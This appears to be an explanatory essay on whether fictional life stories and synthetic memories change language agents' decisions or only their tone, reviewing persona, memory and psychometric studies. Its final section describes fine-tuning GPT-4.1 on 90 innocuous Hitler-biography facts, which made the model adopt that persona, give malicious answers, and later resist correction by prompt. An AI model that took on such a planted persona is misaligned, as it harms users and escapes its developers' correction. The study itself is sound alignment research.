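# Do Invented Autobiographies Give Language Agents Stable Dispositions or Only Surface Styles?

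## What separates a disposition from a style

A language agent is a language model that chooses actions over several steps. It calls software tools, places orders, plays moves in a game or answers customers, and each result feeds into the next choice. Developers often give such an agent a persona, a character to speak and act as. Some also give the persona a fictional past, such as a childhood above the family shop, a first job that ended badly or an experience of fraud. People's histories seem to explain a good deal of how they behave, so it is natural to expect an agent with a history to behave more consistently than one with a list of adjectives. Whether it does depends on whether the invented past changes what the agent does or only its tone and how it describes itself.

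### How an agent comes by a past

A language model starts as a base model, a neural network trained on an enormous body of human writing to predict the next piece of text. It continues any text it receives in the voice that text suggests. Developers turn it into an instruction-tuned assistant by training it further on requests and good responses to them. This training produces a helpful, even-tempered character called the assistant persona, which the model shows unless someone sets another.

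Any such extra training on a smaller, chosen body of text is called fine-tuning. It changes the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its output. Reinforcement learning also changes the weights. The model makes many attempts at a task, a grader gives each attempt a score, or reward, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the model's behaviour varies only with the text in its context window, which is all the text it can take into account at one time. The system prompt is the part of that text that the developer writes and places before the user's first message.

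A developer can give a language agent an invented past in three ways. The first is to put a backstory, a first-person life narrative, into the prompt. *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2024) used this method to make models answer surveys like particular kinds of people. The second is to store many invented memories outside the model and have a search step copy the relevant ones into the context window. The third is to fine-tune the model on the life story, which puts the past in the weights, so the prompt need not mention it. Character training, which according to *Narrative Landscape* (2026) aims to instil traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness, also changes the weights, but its training text need not be a biography.

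The three routes have different weak points. A backstory in the prompt competes with everything else in the context window. A stored memory has no effect unless the search step finds it. A past trained into the weights is present in every conversation, but later training can overwrite it.

Researchers who want to describe the resulting persona usually borrow the Big Five traits from psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. People are scored on these traits by rating statements about themselves, and a model can fill in the same questionnaire. Its answers are easy to collect, but they are self-reports, and it is easy to read too much into them. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) cautions that the dispositions a model claims in a questionnaire may not carry over into what it does. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large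 Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) questions whether the profiles themselves are valid. One known source of error in human questionnaires is acquiescence, a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale whatever the item asks. A respondent who answers this way still gets a personality profile.

### Putting a number on the persona's effect

A disposition here means a tendency to act a certain way under certain conditions, even when the wording, task, payoff, audience and length of the interaction change. A surface style is a change in tone, vocabulary or self-description that doesn't affect the agent's choices. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) similarly distinguishes surface trait expression from consistent behaviour, and reports that models' self-reported traits do not reliably predict what they do.

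Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, take up the psychologist Gordon Allport's 1937 point that different words and acts can express one trait if they serve the same function. An agreeable person, for example, may offer reassurance in one situation and a compromise in another. Conversely, an agent can give two replies with all the same mannerisms of a wary shopkeeper, but approve the refund in one and refuse it in the other.

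So the measurement has to start from an action. Take an action *a*, such as approving a refund, and a context *c*, which covers the task, the stakes, the other party and everything already in the conversation. The persona's effect in that context is

D(c) = P(a | persona, c) − P(a | no persona, c)

The first term is the share of runs in which the agent takes the action with the persona, and the second is the share without it, all else equal. "No persona" in practice means the assistant persona, since a chat model always has some default character. If the agent approves 40% of doubtful refunds with the persona and 60% without it, D(c) is −20 percentage points.

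An agent has a disposition if D(c) keeps its sign and rough size as the context changes. It has a style if its wording changes but D(c) stays near zero in every context. A narrow habit falls between the two, with D(c) large in the original task and near zero in most others.

Three things affect how far D(c) can be trusted. Models give varying answers to the same prompt, so measuring D(c) takes many runs. With rates of 40% and 60%, a hundred runs on each side leave a standard error of about 7 points, and a thousand leave about 2. The context must also allow decisions that the persona could affect. If the instructions forbid all refunds, D(c) will be zero whatever the agent's past. Finally, a memory of fraud puts the word "fraud" in the prompt, and the word alone might lower approvals. A second comparison, which tells the same story about a stranger, would show how much of the effect depends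 on the past being the agent's own.

### An invented example: the refund agent

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to decide on refunds, and the developer gives it a synthetic memory in which it ran a small shop years ago, trusted a customer with a sad story and a missing receipt, and lost a month's takings. The action we count is approving a suspicious request. The made-up figures below show approval rates without the memory, then for three possible agents that have it, with D(c) in brackets.

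| Context | No memory | Style | Narrow habit | Disposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original task: suspicious refunds | 60% | 59% (−1) | 40% (−20) | 40% (−20) |
| New task: doubtful warranty claims | 50% | 51% (+1) | 49% (−1) | 33% (−17) |
| New payoff: a penalty for each honest customer refused | 75% | 74% (−1) | 73% (−2) | 58% (−17) |
| New audience: a customer who argues and threatens to complain | 70% | 70% (0) | 66% (−4) | 52% (−18) |
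| Greater length: the same request after 200 messages | 60% | 61% (+1) | 45% (−15) | 43% (−17) |
| Later training: reinforcement learning that rewards approvals | 85% | 85% (0) | 84% (−1) | 72% (−13) |

The agent in the "style" column may well write that it has been burned before and will look closely at this request, but it approves refunds about as often as an agent with no memory. Anyone who only read its messages, or gave it a questionnaire about trust, would conclude that the memory had worked.

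The narrow habit is harder to detect because it matches the disposition exactly in the original task and survives a long session. It disappears when the claims concern warranties instead of refunds, or when refusing an honest customer starts to have a downside. The memory affects only one kind of request. That may be adequate for a shop that only wants strict refund checks, but it is not a sound basis for predicting how the agent will treat suppliers.

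The approval rate in the last column varies from 33% to 72%. This doesn't count against the disposition, since a sensible agent responds to penalties and arguments. But the gap between this agent and the matching agent without the memory stays between 13 and 20 points, in the same direction. Under the new payoff, the agent approves 58% of suspicious refunds, almost the 60% that the agent without the memory approved in the original task. A tester who forgot to rerun the baseline and compared only these two rates would wrongly report that the memory no longer had an effect.

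### How consistent people are

Two areas of psychology bear on what to expect, and the first is research on life stories. McAdams and McLean (2013), in *Narrative Identity*, define narrative identity as a person's internalised and evolving life story, which joins a reconstructed past to an imagined future and gives life some unity and purpose. People who find redemptive meaning in their troubles tend to report better mental health and well-being, but it is much less clear whether the stories improve well-being or the reverse. In one study they describe, psychotherapy patients wrote brief accounts before each of at least 12 sessions, and the accounts showed a growing sense of control before the patients' symptoms improved. That fits the idea that stories change people, but McAdams and McLean still call for more longitudinal studies and controlled experiments to establish the direction of cause.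 The outcomes studied are also mostly well-being and maturity, rather than single choices such as whether to approve a refund.

*Self-Consciousness as a Construction All the Way Down* describes the psychologist Dan McAdams's model of personality, in which broad traits form the bottom layer, goals and values come next, and the life story comes last. In *The Episodic Man*, McAdams (2021) argues that a person can have marked traits and goals but almost no life story, using Donald Trump as his example, though one biography from public sources is thin evidence for a general claim. A developer who writes an agent a past reverses this order, supplying the life story first and hoping that the traits and goals will follow. This could work for a language model, which has learned from countless texts how characters' pasts and actions go together, but the psychology of life stories gives no particular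 reason to expect it.

The second body of work is the person-situation debate, a long dispute over how well traits predict behaviour. In the 1920s, Theodore Newcomb recorded how 51 boys at a summer camp behaved in 21 situations, looking for stable extraverts and introverts. Mischel (2004) recounts in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* that the average correlation between one situation and another was about 0.14, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Walter Mischel had made such findings famous in a 1968 book, which used the term "personality coefficient" for the correlation of 0.20 to 0.30 that studies repeatedly found between traits measured by questionnaire and behaviour measured some other way.

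These numbers sound worse than they are. Funder (2009), in *Persons, behaviors and situations*, notes that later work raised the upper limit to about 0.40, that famous demonstrations of the power of situations produce effects of similar size, and that correlations in this range are enough to predict a yes-or-no outcome correctly 65 to 70% of the time. In the refund example, if half the runs have the memory, approval rates of 40% with it and 60% without it amount to a correlation of 0.20 between having the memory and refusing. A persona effect of 20 points is therefore about as strong as the link between a person's questionnaire score and a single act. This comparison gives only a rough sense of scale, because the human figure compares people with one another, while D(c) compares one model with itself.

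Defenders of traits had another reply, which was to stop looking at single acts. If the average correlation between situations is *r*, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the expected correlation between two averages over *k* situations each:

r(k) = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

With Newcomb's 0.14 and 21 situations, this comes to 0.77. Boys who look almost random from one situation to the next would largely keep their ranking between an average over 21 situations and an average over another 21. In line with this, *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* concludes that situations matter more for momentary behaviour, and traits matter more for how a person typically acts over long periods.

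However, Mischel and Shoda (1995) argued in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* that averaging discards the most personal part of the pattern. Their evidence came from another summer camp, where observers watched children aged 7 to 13 for an average of 167 hours each over six weeks. Mischel and Shoda compared each child's behaviour with the camp's norm in each of five situations, such as a peer teasing the child or an adult giving a warning. One child was far more verbally aggressive than others when an adult warned him, but less so than average when a peer approached him in a friendly way. Another child showed roughly the reverse. They then split the observations into two sets and checked whether each child's profile was similar in both. The average correlation would have been zero if the variation were noise, but it was 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28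 for whining and 0.19 for prosocial talk.

These are if-then patterns, such as "if an adult warns him, then he lashes out." They also help explain self-reports. In a study of 63 college students, those who considered themselves consistently conscientious were no more consistent across situations than their peers, but their if-then profiles were much more stable, with a correlation near 0.5. Their self-descriptions reflected this stable pattern rather than a uniform level of conscientiousness.

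Funder accepts that such if-then patterns exist but doubts that they add much. In an analysis he cites, people's average levels of behaviour had a stability of around 0.80, while their if-then signatures had a stability of only about 0.30. He also points out that describing behaviour ever more narrowly ends in circular explanations, such as saying that someone is dominant in business meetings because they tend to be dominant in business meetings. Explaining the refund agent's behaviour by its narrow habit is circular in the same way. A conditional pattern counts as a disposition when it carries over to new cases of the same kind, so that a memory of a dishonest stranger makes the agent stricter with strangers over refunds, warranties and credit.

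### A fair standard for agents

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier studies for holding models to a standard that people would not meet. Those studies looked for correlations between Big Five scores and particular behaviours, which rarely exceed 0.20 in humans. People's answers to questions about a specific intention correlate much more strongly with their behaviour, at around 0.47. A weak link between an agent's trait score and one choice is therefore poor evidence that its persona is only a style. Averaging D(c) over many tasks is a fairer test. In the refund table, that average is −17 points for the disposition, −7 for the narrow habit and zero for the style.

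The average should then be checked against the effect in each context, for the reason Mischel and Shoda gave. If the memory makes the refund agent 30 points less likely to approve requests from new customers and 10 points more likely to approve requests from regulars, D(c) is −10 over an equal mix of both. That average hides a firm distinction between the two groups and looks like a weak general suspicion. If the same split recurs with new wording and in other tasks, it should count as a disposition. Models without any invented autobiography already show something similar. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) measured 20 behavioural patterns and found that they were reproducible within one kind of prompt but shifted as the model moved from making its own decisions to giving advice or carrying out tasks.

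In one respect, the standard of evidence can be higher for agents than for people. A tester can assign invented pasts to agents at random and put the same agent through the same situation a thousand times, neither of which is possible with people. Small samples are therefore harder to excuse, and a difference between matched runs is direct evidence of what the invented past causes.

The human record offers less guidance on later training than on any other change. A suspicious clerk who earns a bonus for every approved refund will presumably mellow over the years, and few people would conclude that the suspicion was never real. So if an effect disappears after heavy training towards the opposite, that is weaker evidence of a mere style than if it disappears when someone rewords the request. The amount of training also matters. A disposition that takes ten thousand rewarded approvals to remove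 is sturdier than one that takes fifty, even if D(c) ends at zero in both cases.

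## Life stories and invented memories supplied at run time

Backstories in the prompt and synthetic memories don't change the model's weights and affect it only through the text in the context window. Researchers built most of these methods to simulate survey respondents or characters in conversation, and tested them on those tasks. As a result, there is much more evidence about how models given a persona answer questions than about how they act as agents.

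### Backstories in front of survey questions

In the first step of their Anthology method, Moon and colleagues gave base models the prompt "Tell me about yourself" and collected about 10,000 free-form answers. In one, a narrator in their sixties remembers going to school hungry, and a mother who spent the narrator's allowance on roses when the narrator would rather have had bread and milk. The passage contains no opinions on politics or science, but a reader could make reasonable guesses about the narrator's views. Instruction-tuned models were unsuitable for generating these stories because their answers were short and evasive.

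A story like this may never mention its narrator's education or income, so the second step is a demographic questionnaire. The model answers each question several times with the story in its context window, which gives a probability for each possible answer. The third step matches stories to the real people who took part in a survey. If respondent *i* has the traits t₁ to tₖ, the weight of story *j* for that respondent is

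w(i, j) = Pⱼ(t₁) × Pⱼ(t₂) × … × Pⱼ(tₖ)

Suppose a story leads the model to answer "over 65" in 80% of samples and "no degree" in 50%. Its weight for a respondent with both traits is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Greedy matching gives each respondent the story with the highest weight, even if several respondents share one. The alternative uses each story at most once and maximises the total weight. Finally, the researchers add the respondent's demographic details to the matched story and put both before the survey questions.

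The researchers tested Anthology on three Pew Research Center surveys of American adults, taking six to eight multiple-choice questions from each. Their main measure was the Wasserstein distance, which is how far answers would have to shift along the scale to turn the model's distribution into the human one. On the first survey, Llama-3-70B came within 0.227 of the human answers with greedily matched stories, compared with 0.238 with a list of demographic questions and answers and 0.254 with a short biography assembled from demographic facts. Two random halves of the human sample were 0.057 apart, so the stories helped a little but left most of the gap. But with Mixtral-8x22B, the short biography beat every version of Anthology on the political survey.

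In a control condition, Moon and colleagues attached the respondents' demographic details to randomly chosen stories. The distance for Llama-3-70B rose to 0.270, worse than with the short biography and no story. The mismatched stories apparently moved the answers away from those the demographic details alone would have produced. So the story affects the model's output, at least when the model is choosing answers on a questionnaire.

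A single open question rarely produces a long life story. In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) instead used an interview with questions from an American oral history project, in which the model writes each answer with all its earlier answers in its context. Over such lengths, base models tend to lose consistency or drift off topic. A narrator born and raised in California may later claim to have always lived in another state, or the text may turn into computer code. A second, instruction-tuned model therefore checks every answer for contradictions and stray material, and the base model generates a new answer if the check finds any. This produced about 40,000 backstories, which averaged roughly 2,100 words when the interview had ten questions.

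Kang and colleagues also tested whether a persona answers as a real Republican would or as outsiders imagine a Republican would, a distinction that ordinary opinion questions often miss. They used three surveys on how American partisans see each other. One asked Democrats and Republicans to rate both parties on traits such as morality and intelligence, and the gap between the two sides' ratings was about 1.6 points among people. Mistral-Small produced a gap of about 0.1 when given only a list of demographic answers, and about 1.0 when given either Anthology's stories or the new interviews. With Mixtral-8x22B, the interviews came closer to the human gap than Anthology's stories did, at about 1.3 against 0.65.

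Another survey asked people how they thought the other party rated them, and people tend to exaggerate the hostility. Llama-3.1-70B got the direction of this error wrong when given thin demographic descriptions. With either kind of backstory it got the direction right, but the effect was too small. On the same survey, Kang and colleagues varied the stories given to Mistral-Small. Longer stories brought the answers closer to the human ones. Filtering out contradictions cut the distance from the human answers by 41% for Democratic personas and 54% for Republican ones, so coherence seems to matter a good deal. In several comparisons, however, Anthology's shorter stories came closer to the human figure than the long interviews did, including on how Mixtral's Republican personas judged each party's willingness to subvert democracy.

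All of these measure how well the personas fit a group. If two Democratic personas swapped their answers to a question, the distance for that question would not change. Moon and colleagues also compared the correlations between questions, which would expose scrambled answers, but these correlations also describe the group. Neither paper measured whether a persona gives the same answer when the wording changes, and neither gave personas tasks to carry out. Moon and colleagues list the difference between stated intentions and actual behaviour as a topic for future work.

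These results are also harder to apply to agents because both papers relied mainly on base models, while developers normally build language agents on instruction-tuned ones. Moon and colleagues report that, in their experience, an instruction-tuned model given a backstory takes only positive and helpful actions, whatever the person in the story would have done. They give no figures for this, and their observation concerns 2024 models. If it still holds to any degree, backstories work best in the models that developers are least likely to use for agents.

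*ValueSim* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2025) simulates individuals who had answered 290 questions in the World Values Survey. A model rewrites 232 of each person's answers as a life narrative, which is then used to predict the rest. Three separate prompts analyse the narrative for the person's reasoning, emotions and habits of action, a division taken from Mischel and Shoda's personality theory, and a last prompt merges the three predictions. For 100 simulated people, DeepSeek-V3 picked the right option 50% of the time, compared with 44% when it received the raw answers and 19% by chance.

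The story accounts for only part of the improvement. When Du and colleagues replaced it with the raw answers but kept the three analyses, DeepSeek-V3's average error rose slightly, from 0.244 to 0.256. When they kept the story but dropped the analyses, the error rose to 0.321. The three versions ranked in the same order in all four models they tested. Since the story and the raw answers contain the same facts, swapping them is a fairly clean test of narrative form, which adds little. The outcome measured is again a survey answer.

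### Reading traits back out of a story

A backstory can give an agent a trait only if the text contains usable information about that trait. Wigler, Tsfasman and Hrkalovic (2026), in *Stories of Your Life as Others*, tested this premise by turning questionnaire scores into stories and then trying to recover the scores from the stories. They started with 290 real people who had completed the 60-item HEXACO personality questionnaire, which covers honesty-humility and five traits close to the Big Five. These people had also completed scales for trust, social anxiety and some darker traits.

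Claude Opus 4.6 first turned each person's scores, plus some biographical facts from recorded conversations, into a description of about 1,000 words. GPT-4.1 then played that person in a 24-part life story interview adapted from one by McAdams, producing around 8,000 words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received only the interview and filled in the questionnaire for its narrator. Across the six traits, the recovered scores correlated with the real ones at 0.750 on average, ranging from 0.68 for conscientiousness to 0.83 for extraversion. When people take a longer version of the questionnaire twice, 13 days apart, their scores correlate at about 0.887. The average correlation for the recovered scores was 85% of this human ceiling.

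Several checks suggest that leakage doesn't explain the result. No sentence in the interviews closely matched a questionnaire item. Even after Wigler and colleagues removed all biographical details from the descriptions, other models could identify which of five descriptions an interview was based on about 79% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Generators from several companies did about as well as GPT-4.1. The correlation was 0.882 when the scoring model worked directly from the 1,000-word descriptions, so turning a description into a story loses some information but keeps most of it.

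This shows that a life story can express traits in a form that another model can read, but not that an agent given the story will act on them. One model was given trait scores and wrote text to express them, and another model inferred the scores from the text. No model with the story in its context had to make a choice in a new situation. For example, a scorer who read the memory of the dishonest customer given to the refund agent in the first section would rate the agent low on trust, whether it went on to refuse more refunds or only talked about having been cheated.

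For a story to change how an agent acts, the agent must identify the narrator's trait, and that trait must outweigh the assistant persona's habits when the agent makes a decision. Wigler and colleagues also measured those habits. Without any profile, three leading models scored about 5.0 out of 5 on both honesty-humility and conscientiousness, and between 1.0 and 1.3 on emotionality. So an agent with a very careless narrator in its prompt could still check every invoice twice.

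The study links the invented interviews to the real behaviour of people, not agents. For 248 of the participants, models rated ten features, such as warmth and vulnerability, in both the invented interviews and the participants' own three-minute conversations. Nine of the ten features correlated positively between the two, and the average correlation across all ten was 0.184. This correlation is weak, but a strong one was unlikely because the conversations were short and the models that rated them agreed only moderately. The result suggests that a story written from someone's scores slightly resembles how that person talks.

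Wigler and colleagues also discuss the earlier finding that a persona can change a model's self-reports far more than its behaviour. They point out that the personas in that work were single sentences, and suggest that richer ones might close the gap. The suggestion is reasonable, and the effect of story length that Kang and colleagues found gives it some support, at least for survey answers. The round trip can't settle the question because it doesn't measure what an agent does.

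### Memories that the agent looks up

The retrieval method goes back to *Generative Agents* (2023), which described a simulated small town whose inhabitants ran on ChatGPT. Each began with a one-paragraph description, which the software split into separate memories, for example that John Lin keeps a pharmacy and loves to help people. Everything the character later saw or did joined the same list, called the memory stream. When the character needed to act, the software ranked its memories by

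score = recency + importance + relevance

with each part scaled to run from 0 to 1. Recency decays by 0.5% for every game hour since the software last retrieved the memory, so before scaling it stands at 0.89 after a day and 0.43 after a week. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives when it stores the memory. Relevance is the similarity between the memory and the current situation, which the software computes from embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Two or three times a day, the characters also drew general conclusions from recent events and stored these "reflections" as new memories. The main test was whether the characters were believable, which 100 people judged by ranking their answers to interview questions. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memory systems still use this scoring scheme.

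Under this formula, an invented formative event loses recency as new events pile up, so its retrieval comes to depend on its importance and its resemblance to the task at hand. A memory of a customer with a missing receipt should score high when another customer has lost a receipt, and much lower when a supplier delivers late. Retrieval alone could therefore produce the narrow habit described in the first section, even if the model would have applied the lesson to suppliers with the memory in its prompt.

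*Generative Agents* lets memories accumulate from a starting point. In *MemoryForge*, Tang and Guo (2026) instead start from the person the agent should be and invent the life that led there. They argue that a trait word leaves too much open, because a cautious person whom a friend once defrauded behaves differently from one who grew up in a risk-averse household.

The input is a short description, such as "a 35-year-old scientist in New York". The Context Generator fills in missing facts, including where the person grew up. It then compiles the social and historical background year by year and invents an initial set of relatives and family friends. The Life Organizer chooses milestones the person must have had for the target identity to be plausible. It then divides the life into periods, planning backwards from the present so that the story ends with the person described.

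The third component, the Multi-Resolution Simulator, writes the memories at three levels of detail. Each life period gets a first-person summary. Recurring activities, such as a weekly meeting, get a sentence or two. A few decisive moments become full scenes, in which a "screenwriter" model plans the episode, a "modulator" advances it turn by turn, and a "protagonist" supplies speech, actions and private thoughts. The simulator skips the first three years of life, because people remember almost nothing from them, and concentrates the full scenes in the most recent five years, partly to save computation.

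Tang and Guo write the whole process as one factorised probability:

p(M | π) = p_ctx(c | π) × p_org(P | c, π) × ∏ᵢ p_sim(ℓᵢ, Gᵢ, Eᵢ | P≤ᵢ, c, π, sᵢ)

Here π is the short description, M the finished memory base, c the context and P the plan of life periods. For period *i*, ℓᵢ is the summary, Gᵢ the recurring events, Eᵢ the scenes, and sᵢ all the memories written for earlier periods together with the persona's state at that point. The formula describes what each step depends on, and nobody computes the probabilities. The plan depends on the context, and every period depends on the plan and on the life so far, which is meant to keep the biography coherent.

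For the New York scientist, the result was a biotech researcher called Elena R., whose life story contains 8 period summaries, 18 recurring events and 3 scenes and took about eight minutes to generate. In one scene, a journal accepts her paper after twenty months of work, and her manager immediately brings up the disclosure forms. When the agent is in use, the system retrieves the entries most relevant to the current situation and adds them to the prompt.

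### What the memories changed

Tang and Guo tested the memories on PersonaGym, a public benchmark with 200 personas and 50 questions for each, covering five dimensions. Expected Action measures whether the persona picks a suitable action in a described situation, and Action Justification whether it can explain a choice. Linguistic Habits covers manner of speech, and Persona Consistency covers staying in character. Toxicity Control measures whether the persona stays civil when provoked, so a high score means a polite answer. Two language models score the answers from 1 to 5. The table compares MemoryForge with the plain persona card and with a continuous first-person backstory expanded from the card, as in Anthology.

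| Dimension | Card (GPT-5.4-Mini) | Backstory (GPT-5.4-Mini) | MemoryForge (GPT-5.4-Mini) | Card (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) | MemoryForge (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Action | 4.64 | 4.79 | 4.90 | 4.67 | 4.89 |
| Action Justification | 4.51 | 4.74 | 4.81 | 4.80 | 4.97 |
| Persona Consistency | 4.32 | 4.27 | 4.55 | 4.79 | 4.84 |
| Linguistic Habits | 2.27 | 3.03 | 4.26 | 4.37 | 4.84 |
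| Toxicity Control | 4.97 | 4.92 | 4.52 | 4.08 | 4.02 |
| Average | 4.14 | 4.35 | 4.61 | 4.54 | 4.71 |

With GPT-5.4-Mini, most of the improvement is in how the persona talks. Linguistic Habits rose by almost two points over the plain card, while the average of the other four dimensions rose only from 4.61 to 4.69. The pattern is weaker with Gemini, which already spoke in character with only the card, but Linguistic Habits still gained about twice as much as Expected Action.

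The plain card already scored 4.64 for Expected Action with GPT-5.4-Mini, so any method could add at most 0.36. MemoryForge added 0.26, or 73% of the available room, and it gained the same share for Linguistic Habits. Because the action score started too close to its ceiling to reveal any large effect, the table can't support the conclusion that the memories changed style but not action.

One of the questions that Tang and Guo reproduce suggests why. They ask a divorced truck driver from Texas what he would do if his kayak started taking on water in the middle of a river. All six versions of him, from the plain card to MemoryForge, head for the shore and bail out the water. Tang and Guo prefer MemoryForge's answer because it comes as flowing speech, whereas the others use lists that resemble a safety leaflet. Their point about realism is fair, but it concerns style, and this category is supposed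 to measure action. Almost any character would head for the shore, so the persona's effect D(c) on that choice must be near zero whatever past the agent has.

The scoring is also uncertain because no human raters took part, and a model judge may score the same plan higher when it is written in a vivid Texan voice. The judges assess whether an action suits the description, which is a looser test than whether the agent would choose it again tomorrow. The replies also only describe what the persona would do, and none of the actions are carried out.

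The fall in Toxicity Control may be better evidence that the agent's conduct changed. When someone at a festival mocks his favourite singer, the truck driver with only a card replies that people are free to like different things. The one with memories looks the critic in the eye and tells him to keep walking if he can't say something decent. Tang and Guo see this as a trade-off between acting like a person and responding as cautiously as possible, and note that the answer contains no threats or slurs. Declining to placate someone is a choice as well as a tone, and here the memories moved the agent away from the choice the assistant persona usually makes. But Toxicity Control combines choice and tone in one civility score, and that score hardly changed with Gemini. Developers of customer service agents might not want the change.

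Tang and Guo also tested 50 of the personas with parts of the system removed. Removing the detailed scenes caused the largest drops in Expected Action, Linguistic Habits and Action Justification, while the period summaries mattered most for Persona Consistency. To the extent that the judges can be trusted, concrete episodes seem to affect which actions the persona describes. The civility score tended to rise when memories were missing, which fits the idea that a detailed past weakens the model's default politeness.

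Another test in *MemoryForge* crossed two models playing the persona with two models writing the memories. The choice of role-playing model accounted for 87.7% of the variation in the overall score, and the choice of memory-writing model for 12.3%. *MemoryForge* takes this as a sign that the method is robust, since it works with either writer. But the two writers probably invented different lives for the same card, and swapping those lives made little difference to the score, so PersonaGym seems to reward a rich past that suits the card, largely regardless of which past it is. To test the claim about the two cautious people, one would give two agents the same card but different histories, one with the fraud and one with the careful parents, and look for different decisions. *MemoryForge* does not include that comparison.

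In the second benchmark, SimulatorArena, the persona plays a user who asks an AI assistant for help, for instance with a party invitation. Tang and Guo used 35 personas and 34 tasks. They measured how many of the specified writing and interaction style features the persona showed, and how well a model judge could tell the simulated user from a real one. The second score is how far the judge's accuracy was from 50%, so lower is better.

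| Method (GPT-5.4-Mini) | Distance from chance | Writing style | Interaction style |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemoryForge | 0.98 | 90.6% | 98.6% |
| Plain card | 4.90 | 88.4% | 97.8% |
| DeepPersona (many sampled attributes and life stories) | 10.78 | 78.0% | 84.4% |
| SimsChat (structured profile) | 20.59 | 72.3% | 88.5% |
| Anthology-style backstory | 22.55 | 75.1% | 85.2% |
| Big5Chat (Big Five traits and narrative) | 22.55 | 72.9% | 87.5% |

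The plain card beat all four other elaborated personas here. With Gemini it again led them on both style measures, although two of them did better at passing for real users. Tang and Guo suspect that the cards in this benchmark were already dense and well written, so expanding them introduced details that clashed with the original. Their examples partly support this. More biography made the persona more talkative and less like the person it was supposed to imitate. The real user's first message about the party is short and rough, while the Anthology-style persona opens with the date, the venue, the food and a note that dogs are welcome.

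MemoryForge avoided that problem, but its lead over the card is small. All the distances in the table are multiples of 1/102, which suggests about a hundred judgements per method. With that many judgements, the standard error of the judge's accuracy is around 5 percentage points, which is larger than the difference between 0.98 and 4.90. For this task, a good card appears to provide nearly all the benefit.

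### Keeping the persona's core facts within reach

A memory store that grows during use makes retrieval a problem again. The facts that define the persona sit in the same list as thousands of trivial recent events, and the search step may stop finding them. *ID-RAG* (Platnick, Bengueddache and colleagues, 2025) stores those facts in a separate graph of simple statements (for example, that Alice is politically conservative), and the agent queries this graph before every action. In the baseline, which follows the design of *Generative Agents*, the agent has to work out who it is from its general memories each time.

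They compared the two in a simulated mayoral election with two candidates, Alice and Bob, over seven steps that each stood for an hour. Both candidates also had invented memories of their past, which were the same in every condition. At each step the candidates took a 20-question quiz about their own identity, and the researchers scored how similar their answers were to the correct ones. With GPT-4o mini, the separate store had raised Alice's score from 0.51 to 0.58 and Bob's from 0.52 to 0.60 by the last step. Since the agents could consult the store during the quiz, and the correct answers came from that store, the improvement is, if anything, surprisingly small.

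The evidence on actions is more mixed. GPT-4.1 rated from 1 to 10 how well each action fitted the candidate's identity. In both GPT models, Alice's actions scored higher when she had the separate store, and higher still when the prompt included her whole identity at every step, which is easy with an identity of 16 statements. Platnick and colleagues report that Bob's scores improved only when the prompt included his full identity, and only after the first few steps. They attribute his lower scores partly to a clash between his views and the election's focus on the environment. Each condition had just four runs, and seven steps is a short test of coherence over time.

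Results from a third model, Qwen2.5-7B, showed a weakness in this kind of rating. Its agents kept falling into repetitive conversations, yet their actions scored around 9 out of 10 for fit with their identity in every condition, with or without the store. An agent that repeats a few safe, in-character actions can look consistent to such a judge, so a high rating must be interpreted alongside the range of situations in which the agent had to choose.

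## Training on biographies and stories about characters

Training a past into a model's weights avoids the problems of retrieving stored memories, but it can change much more about the model than the training text describes. Most experiments use the life of a famous person or fictional character and look for its effects on the model's answers and choices.

### From Beethoven's childhood to ninety facts

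Shao, Li and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt in *Character-LLM*, using nine figures, including Beethoven, Cleopatra and Lord Voldemort. They gave GPT-3.5 passages from each figure's Wikipedia page and had it list scenes that had probably taken place. GPT-3.5 then wrote each scene as a script, with dialogue and the figure's private thoughts. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of LLaMA 7B, a small base model, on each figure's scenes, which numbered about 1,600 and totaled about 750,000 words. They also added fewer than 100 "protective" scenes that showed each figure baffled by questions from outside their world. These scenes stopped the Beethoven model from writing Python code.

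The trained models did pick up the invented details. In an interview about his parents, the Beethoven model described a father who beat him for mistakes in his playing, while ChatGPT, with a description of Beethoven in its prompt, gave mostly encyclopedic facts. GPT-3.5 graded interviews with all nine figures. The trained models beat two instruction-tuned models of the same size on personality, memory, stability and avoiding knowledge the figure couldn't have, but they struggled to reflect the figures' values. Shao and colleagues suspect that the trained models' shorter answers lowered their scores. That may be right, but values are the part of the test closest to a disposition, and the interviews mostly called for memories and opinions rather than decisions.

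In *Weird Generalization*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) produced a far larger change with far less text. They wrote 90 short question-and-answer pairs that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a taste for Wagner. Each answer is harmless and fits many other people. After fine-tuning on these pairs, GPT-4.1 took on Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned, giving malicious answers on subjects the training data did not cover. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, says in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that they kept political topics out of the training data, yet the model talked about reclaiming territory for Germany. About 70 facts were enough in one variation, and a similar method worked for US presidents, including early ones who appear much less often in online text. Evans also calls the setup contrived, since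 the researchers adjusted it until the effect appeared.

Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) repeated the training in *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* and tested the model at different stages. GPT-4.1 identified as Hitler in 71% of answers after two passes through the facts and in 99% after five. They then filled the prompt with answers that contradicted the persona, such as one saying that an AI has no body and so wears no glasses. This recovered 68% of the lost alignment after two passes but only 14% after five, so more training made the persona much harder to counteract through the prompt.

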